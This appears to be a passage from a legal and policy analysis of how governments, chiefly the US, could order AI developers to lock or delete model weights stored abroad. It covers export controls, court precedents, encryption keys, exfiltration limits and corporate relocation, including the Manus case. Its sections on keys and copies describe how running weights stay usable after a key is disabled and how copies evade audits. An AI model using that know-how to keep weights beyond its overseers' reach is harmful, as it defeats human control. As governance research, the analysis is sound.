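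Closed weights fit the American definition of a trade secret well, because they are valuable to rivals and developers work hard to keep them secret. Section 1837 of title 18 extends federal trade secret law to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an organization formed under American law, or if someone committed an act in furtherance of the offence in the United States. A court could therefore order an American engineer in London to return a stolen copy. But a developer cannot steal its own secret, and a subsidiary that holds the weights under a licence from its parent has not stolen them. The parent would first have to end the licence and demand the file back, if the contract allows that.

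BIS classified weights as a kind of technology in January 2025. In its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department apparently went further and treated a whole model as controlled technology, which Mayer Brown considers unprecedented. Under the EAR's definition, technology must be needed to develop or use some item, but the letter did not identify one for the models. The definition does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before today's AI. Classifying weights as technology lets BIS restrict only their movement and release.

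If model weights count as information, the government can demand a copy as evidence, but it has less power to stop them crossing a border because IEEPA exempts informational materials.

### Control matters more than location

American courts have long ordered companies to hand over records they keep abroad. In the best-known case, a New York grand jury demanded business records held in Switzerland by Marc Rich & Co. A.G., a Swiss commodity trader under investigation for tax evasion. The company refused, arguing that it was outside the court's jurisdiction and that Swiss law barred it from disclosing them. The judge fined it $50,000 for each day it did not comply.

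The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the fine in 1983. It found enough evidence that the company had taken part in acts in New York to give the court jurisdiction, and rejected the objection that the documents were in Switzerland: "The test for the production of documents is control, not location." That August, federal agents stopped a plane at Kennedy Airport and seized two steamer trunks of the company's documents. The Swiss authorities seized other records to keep them in Switzerland, but the fine continued. By the time the Marc Rich companies pleaded guilty in October 1984, they had paid about $21 million.

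Jurisdiction is easier to establish over a Delaware company than it was over Marc Rich's company, so the dispute would mostly be about control. Courts in New York often ask whether a company has the practical ability to get the documents, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, requires a legal right to them. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), the Ninth Circuit refused to make an American accounting firm produce its Swiss affiliate's records, because the two firms were separately owned and the American firm could not compel the Swiss one to hand them over. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary would usually meet either test. A parent that owns 45% of a joint venture might meet neither, unless a contract gave it access.

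Electronic files raised a new difficulty because staff in one country can fetch them from another without travelling. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which were on a server in Dublin. Microsoft could retrieve them from the United States but refused, and in 2016 the Second Circuit ruled in its favour. The judges applied *Morrison* and found that the 1986 statute behind the warrant did not extend abroad. They considered the statute's focus to be the customer's privacy, which they thought would be invaded in Ireland, where Microsoft would obtain the emails. Four judges who wanted to rehear the case thought the relevant act was the disclosure to the government, which would happen in the United States.

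Congress ended the dispute in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act requires communications and computing providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant, and the Supreme Court dismissed the old case as moot. The act covers what these companies hold for their customers, so it would not normally apply to a developer's own weights. It is still relevant because Congress adopted the control test for files and said clearly that the test applies abroad.

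### From producing a file to locking it

Marc Rich, Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act all concern the production of records. When a company produces a file, the government gets a copy and the original stays usable where it was. Locking or deleting the file is a greater intrusion because it changes what people in the host state can do with it. Returning the file involves both production and deletion, since someone has to send a copy home and then delete the one abroad.

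Past cases support extending the control test this far. Courts can give orders about foreign property to anyone under their jurisdiction, and English judges were already doing so in the eighteenth century. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), which concerned an American selling fake Bulova watches in Mexico, the US Supreme Court confirmed that a court may command people before it to "cease or perform acts outside its territorial jurisdiction". Regulators have also ordered the deletion of AI models. Under a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the photo app company Everalbum had to destroy the models it had trained on users' photos. Everalbum was an American company and had agreed to the terms, so the case is little guide to what happens when an order meets resistance from abroad.

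But control only shows that a company can obey an order. The government still needs the legal power to give it, and a power to collect evidence doesn't include a power to lock a model. The Microsoft dispute also suggests a territorial objection, since even the judges who sided with the government relied on the fact that the disclosure would take place in the United States. If a Californian company sends a command that wipes a server in Norway, nothing is disclosed in the United States, and the main effect is in Norway.

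This objection is much weaker if the company can lock the file by withholding something at home, such as an encryption key in California. The company then does nothing on Norwegian territory, and the order resembles a refusal to export chips. An order to lock weights is therefore easier to defend than an order to delete them, at least when the key is in the home state. Locking is also easier to reverse if officials were wrong about the danger.

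### When foreign law forbids compliance

A host state's blocking law does not automatically excuse a company from an American court order. The Supreme Court made this clear in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), in which two French aircraft makers cited French law against a request for documents about a plane crash in Iowa. Judges must instead apply a comity test, comity being the respect that courts owe to other countries' laws. The Supreme Court listed five factors:

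- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- which state's important interests would suffer more if it lost

The Ninth Circuit also considers how much hardship the order would cause and whether it is likely to work. In *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), it upheld a fine of $10,000 a day against a Chinese state-owned company that had cited China's secrecy laws.

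Suppose a federal court orders a Californian developer to lock a copy of its model weights stored in Lyon, and the French government forbids the developer to comply. The importance of the lock favours the order, because one usable copy is enough to run the model. The order's specificity also favours it if the order names the model and the data centre, as does the information's American origin if the developer trained the model in California.

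The other two depend on what France is doing. If French officials only want to keep a useful model, an American judge would probably give more weight to the danger and enforce the order. If they have already disconnected the servers and posted guards, the United States can get what it wants without the order, and France has a strong interest in managing its own emergency. A judge might then leave the matter to diplomats. Courts developed the test for evidence in lawsuits, so they would also have to decide how well it suits an order to disable something abroad.

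The developer could be prosecuted in France if it obeyed and fined daily in California if it refused. At the Marc Rich rate, the fine would total about $18 million a year, which a leading developer might be willing to pay. Judges can set a higher rate for a richer company.

### The short life of category 4E091

Imposing conditions before the weights leave the country would be simpler. The United States briefly did so under the AI Diffusion Rule, or *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

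Category 4E091 covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, counting any used for fine-tuning. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take roughly three months to do that many. BIS set the threshold there because the weights of smaller models were already in data centres around the world, and foreign developers had comparable models.

The rule left out open models, whose developers publish the weights, and closed models less powerful than the best open one. As Freshfields' *AI Models, Chips, and Data Centers Targeted* (2025) points out, the threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. This was sensible, because nobody needs to steal a model weaker than a free one. But the threshold was a count of operations, which is a rough measure of danger. A developer can use distillation to give a small model much of a large one's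 ability while staying below the threshold.

Exporting weights in category 4E091 to any country required a licence, and BIS would normally refuse one for companies from outside a group of trusted countries. An exception covered companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States or one of 18 allies and partners, including Britain and Norway. It let them store weights almost anywhere except China and other arms-embargoed countries, if the data centre was secure enough. An American developer's British subsidiary could therefore have kept a copy in Norway without a licence.

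According to the copy of the regulation in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the security conditions required the weights to be on dedicated devices, the operator to vet staff, and an outside assessor to certify the data centre's basic security every year. The rule did not require the developer to keep a key in the United States or to be able to lock the weights remotely.

It was also less strict about foreign staff than the June 2026 letter initially was. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), trusted companies did not need a licence to share controlled weights with their permanent regular employees of any nationality.

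The boldest part of the AI Diffusion Rule was its claim over weights produced abroad. The United States claims authority over many advanced chips made in Taiwan because their makers use American technology. Under the rule, if a foreign data centre used such chips to train a model above the threshold, the weights were also subject to the EAR. A British company with no American owners, staff or customers could have needed a US licence to send its own model from Norway to Brazil.

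The model's connection to the United States is remote. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, the European Community had already denied that technology keeps American nationality when it goes abroad. Here the United States was claiming jurisdiction over something that the technology had only helped to make. BIS replied, in effect, that nobody could train such a model without chips of this kind. This explains why the rule might have worked, but it does not give the United States a better claim to the model than Britain or Norway has.

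The question never came up in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, so a developer that sent weights abroad had to trust officials not to change their minds.

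The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed category 4E091 but kept the worldwide scope of the rule on foreign-made chips, as Morrison Foerster explains. The United States therefore still claims authority over the advanced chips in a Norwegian data centre, but it no longer claims authority over model weights just because someone trained them there.

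### What still governs a transfer of weights

Export controls can still apply to model weights after the repeal. Unpublished American software and technology are generally subject to the EAR even if no category mentions them. Companies can send unlisted items to most countries without a licence, but they need one to send them to embargoed countries, to many of the companies on the Entity List, or for uses such as missile design. A specialized model might also fall into an older category, for example if its weights were required for producing a listed weapon component. Sanctions separately forbid US persons to supply anyone whose property the Treasury has frozen.

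BIS can also send another company a letter like the one Anthropic received. In June 2026 Just Security predicted that, without broader safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department might have only private directives like these. BIS has at least one option that is more public. Mayer Brown suggests that it could use 0Y521, a holding category that lets it control an unlisted item quickly while it works out a permanent rule. In January 2020 BIS used this category for certain AI software that analyses satellite images, requiring a licence for every destination except Canada.

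Since 2016 the EAR have not treated sending or storing a file abroad as an export if it has strong end-to-end encryption and the sender does not deliberately store it in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. The sender must also not give a third party, such as the data centre, the means to decrypt it. Giving someone the key requires a licence if exporting the unencrypted file would require one and the sender knows that the recipient will use the key to open it. A developer could therefore keep encrypted weights in Norway for years without exporting them, but could then export them by emailing someone the password.

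### Keys, copies and proof

Developers usually encrypt stored weights, and a server needs a key to load them. The key may be in a tamper-resistant device in another country. If whoever controls that device disables the key, the stored file becomes useless, wherever it is.

A running model is harder to lock because the server already holds the decrypted weights in memory and can keep working after someone disables the key. An engineer with enough access could also save an unencrypted copy. The developer therefore also has to cut off staff access and shut down the servers, preferably before anyone knows the order is coming.

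A company can also split a key between several people. If any three of five keyholders can open the weights, three have to refuse to keep the file locked. If opening the file takes two halves of a key, one in California and the other in London, either government can have the weights locked but neither can open them alone. Governments that distrust each other might accept this more readily than a key in Washington.

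A lock is only useful if it covers every copy. A developer may have versions saved during training, backups, compressed versions, and copies on each group of servers that handles customer requests. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight, or half a terabyte at 4 bits, and either fits on a portable drive. Investigators can search for exact duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints, but changing a single weight changes the file's fingerprint.

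The developer can give officials an inventory, access logs and a record that it disabled the keys. It can also let an outside auditor inspect the servers. The FTC also required Everalbum to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, which at least exposes a lying executive to prosecution for perjury. Together, these measures can show convincingly that the known copies are locked or gone.

Audits and logs cannot show that no other copy of the weights exists. An auditor can watch a technician destroy a drive but cannot inspect every drive in the world, and logs do not record what someone does after switching them off. BIS made a similar point about theft in the AI Diffusion Rule, warning that it would be difficult to stop weights spreading further after even one diversion.

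Limits on outgoing data can provide better evidence. Under the repealed rule, data centres had to monitor and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. Connections fast enough to leak the weights within six months needed extra protection. For a two-terabyte model, that threshold is about 130 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet connections. If reliable records show that only 100 gigabytes have ever left a data centre, nobody has sent the full file out over the network. Someone could still have carried a drive out of the building, so the evidence also depends on the guards and staff.

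### The copy in Norway

Suppose first that the example group keeps the only key to its Norwegian copy of the weights in California. The Delaware parent can disable the key within minutes of receiving the example order, without help from anyone in Britain or Norway. The order binds an American company and concerns an act on American soil, so the United States has the strongest claim to jurisdiction, although it still needs a statute such as IEEPA. Disabling the key would not stop the weights from being used if the Norwegian servers had already loaded them and nobody shut the servers down, or if the UK subsidiary had made a copy with its own key.

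If the key is in Britain instead, someone at the UK subsidiary has to disable it. An American court would probably find that the parent controls the copy, because it owns the whole subsidiary, and could fine the parent until the weights were locked. The parent could then instruct the subsidiary's board or replace its members. If British ministers forbade the subsidiary to comply, the court would have to apply the comity test, and the weights would stay unlocked in the meantime. The US government might do better to ask Norway for help, because Norwegian authorities could disconnect the servers under their own law without the key.

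## Moving the company or founding it elsewhere

The Delaware parent has so far been the easiest target for a US order, because the government can fine it and search its US offices. A developer that expects such an order could try to escape it beforehand by changing the parent's nationality, giving up a foreign subsidiary or sending the model abroad. Its founders could also have started the company in another country.

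### The exits

Reincorporation changes the parent company's nationality. Delaware law lets a company transfer to another country and keep its contracts, debts and staff. The board proposes the move and holders of a majority of the votes must approve it, so a few people may be able to decide in a founder-controlled group. The company then applies to the new country's register. Singapore has accepted such transfers since 2017 and takes up to two months to process one.

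Alternatively, the group can place the Delaware company under a foreign parent. It forms a holding company in Singapore, and the Delaware company's shareholders exchange their shares for shares in the holding company, usually through a merger. The Delaware company becomes a subsidiary but remains American. The group can then transfer its other foreign companies to the Singapore parent, so that no American company owns them.

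Selling a subsidiary requires a buyer, a negotiation and often a government's approval. Britain's National Security and Investment Act requires advance clearance for many purchases of more than 25% of an AI company, and the first review can take 30 working days. In a spin-off, the parent gives the subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders. This requires no buyer, but the new company needs its own finances and management.

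Model weights can leave much faster. Sending a two-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. The parent can assign its patents by signing a document, but this achieves little because a patent gives rights only in the country that granted it. US tax law generally treats a transfer of weights or patents to a foreign company in the group as a sale in return for royalties.

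Founders can also start abroad. Registering a company in Singapore takes a day or two, but they then have to find researchers, money and chips. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 and released its first model in September, though that model was far smaller than the leading ones.

| Exit | Link it cuts | Links that remain | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
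| Reincorporating the parent | US incorporation | US offices, staff and shareholders | Two to six months |
| Foreign parent on top | US incorporation of the ultimate parent | The Delaware company and whatever it still owns | Two to six months |
| Selling a subsidiary | Ownership and control | US-person staff and American technology | Three months to a year |
| Spinning off a subsidiary | The parent's control | The same shareholders, at least at first | Six months to a year or more |
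| Moving weights and patents | Location, and sometimes ownership | American origin, and anyone in the US who holds a key | Hours for files, weeks for paperwork |
| Founding abroad | Incorporation and head office | The founders' citizenship, and often US investors and chips | Days to register, a year or more to build |

### Manus

The AI company Manus combined several of these exits. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in 2022, launched Manus in March 2025, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). The product is an AI agent that uses other companies' models to carry out tasks such as research with little supervision. In April 2025 the Silicon Valley venture fund Benchmark led a $75 million investment. Semafor then reported that the US Treasury was asking whether its outbound investment rule covered the deal. This gave the company a reason to look less Chinese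 to Washington as well.

In July Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. It dismissed most of its roughly 120 employees in China and kept just over 40 core staff, according to 宋 (2026) in *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期*. On 29 December its chief executive, Xiao Hong, agreed to sell the company to Meta for more than $2 billion. The deal took only about ten days from first contact to signature, according to 高 and 宋 (2026) in *Manus第二季，浪子回头*. Meta said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to Fortune (2025).

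About a week later, China's Commerce Ministry said it would check the deal against the laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao, both based in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about the rules on foreign investment and then told them they could not leave the country. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays this account from the Financial Times. The foreign ministry said it knew nothing about the bans.

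On 27 April the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to reverse it. Its one-sentence decision gave no reasons. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), China had never before ordered companies to undo a completed deal under its 2021 security review measures. *Manus宣布恢复独立运营* (程, 2026) explains that Article 12 of those measures requires the parties to dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation before the deal.

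Meta maintained that the deal was legal but unwound it. In early June it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus announced the separation on 11 August and said it would delete data that some users had created since the sale. It resumed independent operation on 1 September, a little over four months after the order. The earlier investors Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China) had bought the shares back from Meta for $2 billion, according to market sources quoted in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

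In October the parent company, Butterfly Effect, raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, and the three earlier investors also took part (AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026)). The round valued the company at $4 billion, so the new shares amount to roughly an eighth of it. No breakdown of the rest is public, but a person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that Chinese capital now dominates. Before the buyback, Tencent reportedly planned to take the largest stake without taking control.

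The exit bans appear to be over. Lianhe Zaobao reported this from an unnamed source, and the report has some support because Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September, when Manus released its new version. Manus still has its overseas headquarters in Singapore, although all 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing. It may return more fully to China, as it has reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated there that could list in Hong Kong.

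### What gave Beijing its hold

The company's nationality does little to explain the NDRC's order. By April 2026 Manus had a Singapore headquarters and an American owner, and the NDRC did not argue that it was nonetheless Chinese. The order referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project" without naming a legal entity. O'Melveny reads the word as a sign that officials were looking past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it.

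The legal basis was territorial. China's review measures cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China, and the team had built the product there. But most of the business had left China five months before Meta bought it, so the NDRC was stretching the meaning of investment in China to cover the purchase. Chinese state media criticized the company's move as "bath-style" expansion abroad, meaning an attempt to wash off its origins.

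Officials had considered other laws. Export controls and data rules might have justified penalties, but O'Melveny notes that they give no power to reverse a change of owner. Competition law does give that power, but using it would have required a long review and published reasons.

A legal basis alone would have achieved little in Singapore, but Beijing could put pressure on the founders because they were in China. An exit ban depends on a person's presence, not nationality, and Chinese law also lets the authorities stop foreigners from leaving in some cases. But nationality probably helps to explain why Xiao and Ji answered the summons, since someone with family, property and old colleagues in China cannot easily stay away forever.

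It is hard to say how much the bans contributed. Meta had its own reasons to comply, since customers based in China, mostly advertisers, brought in about $18 billion, or 11% of its revenue, in 2024. The timing suggests that Beijing was restricting the founders' travel to make sure the separation went through. In August, according to 信報's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the bans and that regulators had promised to leave Manus alone once the split was complete.

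The bans also did not stop the work in Singapore. The founders ran the team there by daily video call, and 高 and 宋 report that revenue rose about fivefold in three months and that none of the 150 employees left. Beijing wanted to reverse a sale, and a sale requires signatures from a few identifiable people. The same pressure could have helped a government stop a training run only if the founders had been willing to order their staff to stop.

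China has since made the method easier to repeat. Under border rules in force since 15 September 2026, officials can stop citizens from leaving the country if their violations of technology export rules endanger industrial or technological security. Citizens whose crimes abroad endangered national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return, according to the Associated Press' *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026). Order 837, the outbound investment regulation, covers the companies. These rules give founders who plan to leave a reason to do so before their technology becomes important enough for China to control.

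### How US tax law treats inversions

American companies have been moving their legal homes abroad since the 1980s, usually to pay less tax. In an inversion, a foreign company becomes the parent of an American one while many of the same people go on owning the business. Congress responded in 2004 with section 7874 of the tax code, which depends on how much of the new parent the American company's former shareholders own because of their old shares:

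- At 80% or more, the US taxes the new parent as an American company.
- From 60% to just under 80%, it accepts the new parent as foreign but taxes certain gains from the move for ten years without the usual deductions.
- Below 60%, section 7874 does not apply.

If the American company is worth V and merges with a foreign company worth F, and shareholders receive shares in proportion to the value of their company, the former American shareholders own V / (V + F) of the combined company. If a developer puts an empty holding company on top instead, F is zero and they own 100%. To get below 80%, the developer needs a foreign partner worth more than a quarter of its own value, and to get below 60%, more than two thirds.

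A developer worth $900 billion would have to merge with a foreign company worth more than $225 billion to avoid being taxed as American, and with one worth more than $600 billion to fall outside section 7874 altogether. Few foreign companies are that large, and fewer would agree to merge.

An exception applies to groups with substantial business in the new country. Treasury regulations require at least 25% of the group's employees, pay, assets and income to be there. A developer could meet this test only by actually moving a large part of its work.

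The Treasury has also tightened the calculation when companies have found ways around it. In 2016 Pfizer planned to merge with Allergan, an Irish company, in a deal worth about $160 billion that would have left Pfizer's shareholders with 56% of the combined company. The Treasury then stopped counting shares that a foreign company had issued in recent purchases of American companies, which made Allergan much smaller in the calculation. Pfizer abandoned the merger two days later.

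Section 7874 removes a tax reason for leaving but does not prohibit leaving, and it treats a company as American only for tax purposes. A Singapore parent could pay US tax as an American company and still not be a US person under sanctions or export rules. A developer moving to avoid a ban on training would probably accept the tax bill.

### Export licences, security reviews and evasion

A developer that relocates abroad makes an export when it transfers what its staff know or what its servers hold, but not when it moves only its head office. Model weights sent to Singapore, for example, remain subject to the EAR. The developer can usually send them without a licence, but BIS could require one by sending a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

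The United States can also undo foreign purchases of American businesses. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, reviews these purchases, and the president can order a buyer to sell. The Chinese company Kunlun bought the American dating app Grindr in two stages, in 2016 and 2018, and had to sell it in 2020 because the committee worried about users' data. But this power is poorly suited to stopping a developer from moving itself abroad. A Singapore holding company mostly owned by Americans and run from California does not count as foreign under the committee's rules. The committee would also have little to review if founders had built the business abroad from the start.

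Most orders under IEEPA forbid any transaction that "evades or avoids" their terms or has that purpose, and the EAR contain a similar ban. These bans apply only once an order or rule exists, so a company that moves in March because it fears a law has not evaded that law if Congress passes it in September.

The Treasury's Iran regulations bar an American parent from changing its procedures so that a foreign affiliate can make Iranian deals without the parent's approval, if such deals previously needed it. A president could copy this clause into an AI order to stop a parent from suddenly giving its British managers full control over training runs.

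### What still binds a company that has left

Chips are probably the strongest remaining link to US law. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology. An advanced AI chip made in Taiwan is subject to US law, even if it has never been in the United States, when the chip is of a controlled type, the factory relies on American equipment or software, and the rule covers the destination or user. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the second condition is usually met.

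In 2020, BIS extended the rule to chips that other companies made to the Chinese company Huawei's designs. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and ended deliveries in September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021. The rule cost Huawei a great deal of money and set it back about three years, but the company stayed in business and in 2023 released a phone with an advanced chip made in China.

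A developer that moved its head office to Singapore would also lose the exemption that lets US-headquartered companies get advanced chips there without a licence. If the US government disapproved of the move, it could delay the licence the developer would then need.

American investors and customers also stay under US jurisdiction, as do US citizens who follow their employer to Singapore. The current outbound investment rule would not stop investors from funding a developer there, since it concerns China, but the president could use IEEPA to forbid dealings with a named company. Banks and cloud providers would then quickly stop serving the company, even outside the United States, because most of them need access to dollars. This would be a drastic step against a company from a friendly country, whose government would certainly object.

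### The spyware companies

Companies that sell spyware to governments have a longer record of relocating. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024) traced 435 connected companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries, and found that vendors often changed names and jurisdictions.

Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, founded Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware. He worked in Cyprus until a police investigation in 2019. The business then moved its base to Greece, and used companies in Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. BIS restricted several of them in 2023, and in 2024 the Treasury froze the American assets of Dilian, some associates and more of the companies. The security firm Recorded Future saw Predator activity fall after this, but later found new servers and new customers.

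Germany had more success with FinFisher, a Munich company. Prosecutors suspected it of selling spyware to Turkey through a company in Bulgaria without an export licence. They searched its offices in 2020 and later moved to seize its money, and it filed for insolvency in 2022. Putting a foreign company on the contract gave FinFisher little protection because its staff and bank accounts were still in Germany.

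An AI developer is much harder to move than a spyware vendor, which can work with a few dozen engineers and ordinary servers. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and neither is easy to hide. Running a finished model takes far less of both, so a small group with a copy of the weights could operate much like Intellexa, opening a new company whenever a government closed the old one.

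### Would strict rules drive developers abroad?

Opponents of AI regulation often warn that developers will leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, and OpenAI has since opened several European offices. In 2024 OpenAI also argued that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could make engineers and entrepreneurs leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so this prediction was not tested. California passed a milder law in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco.

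Threats like these are easy to make, and their failure to come true under mild laws is weak evidence of what would happen under strict ones. Bitcoin mining is a more worrying precedent. It needs specialized computers and a lot of power, yet many miners left China within months when the country banned it in 2021. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the American share of worldwide mining rose from 17% in April to 35% in August. China's reported share fell from 46% to zero but was back above 20% by September, which suggests that many miners had stayed and hidden.

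The spyware industry provides some evidence for the same view. In late 2021 Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could easily sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. Israeli specialists later started several spyware companies in Barcelona, although the weather and lower living costs also attracted them.

Evidence from environmental law is more reassuring. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed studies of whether pollution rules push industry abroad and found that they do, but that the effect is small compared with that of factors such as wages, transport and access to markets. The effect was larger in the most polluting and energy-intensive industries. AI training uses a lot of energy, but compliance has so far been a small part of its cost.

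Most inversions also left executives and researchers where they were, because the companies only wanted a lower tax rate. AI developers have strong reasons to stay in the United States, including access to investors, chips and colleagues. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the country had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch had tracked.

What a developer gains by leaving the United States depends largely on what triggers the rule. A law that applies to every model companies sell in the country would still cover a developer that moved to Singapore, unless the developer also gave up its American customers. A developer has something to gain by leaving if the law applies only to American companies or to training on American soil.

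Moderate safety rules would therefore probably cause a few companies to relocate and delay some products, but not cause a mass departure. But a long ban on large training runs would force a developer to choose between leaving and giving up its main business. It might leave gradually, building new data centres and hiring new staff abroad year after year, and officials might not notice until most of the move was over.

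### The example group moves to Singapore

Suppose the example group acts six months before the order. It puts a Singapore holding company at the top of the group, moves its shares in the UK subsidiary and the venture to that company, and leaves its staff where they are. The Delaware company is still American, so the order binds it and its 1,000 employees in the United States. If the key to the Norwegian copy of the weights is still in California, the government can have that copy disabled as before.

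The US government has less power over the UK subsidiary. No American company owns it any more, so an order to the Delaware company to replace the subsidiary's board would fail. The government could instead order the holding company's directors personally to act, since anyone who works in California is under US jurisdiction. To avoid that, the directors would have to leave the US too, and those who are American citizens would still have to obey the US government while abroad. The 60 US persons in Britain are in the same position as before.

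The move would also be expensive. The former shareholders would own 100% of the new parent, so the US would still tax it as an American company. To qualify for the exception, the group would need at least a quarter of its employees (300 of 1,200), pay, assets and income to be in Singapore. The venture's staff would not count, because the group owns less than half of the venture. If the head office actually moved, the group would also need licences for new chips in Singapore.

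If the group waits until the order arrives, it will almost certainly be too late to move. Registration in Singapore alone may take two months, while the order takes effect at once. Under Delaware law, a company that transfers abroad keeps its existing obligations, and the order can name successors and forbid any transfer of shares, keys or weights. An executive who pushed the move through to escape the order could go to prison for wilful evasion. The group could still send the weights to Singapore in an afternoon, but doing so would breach the order, and the government would then need Singapore's help to have them locked.
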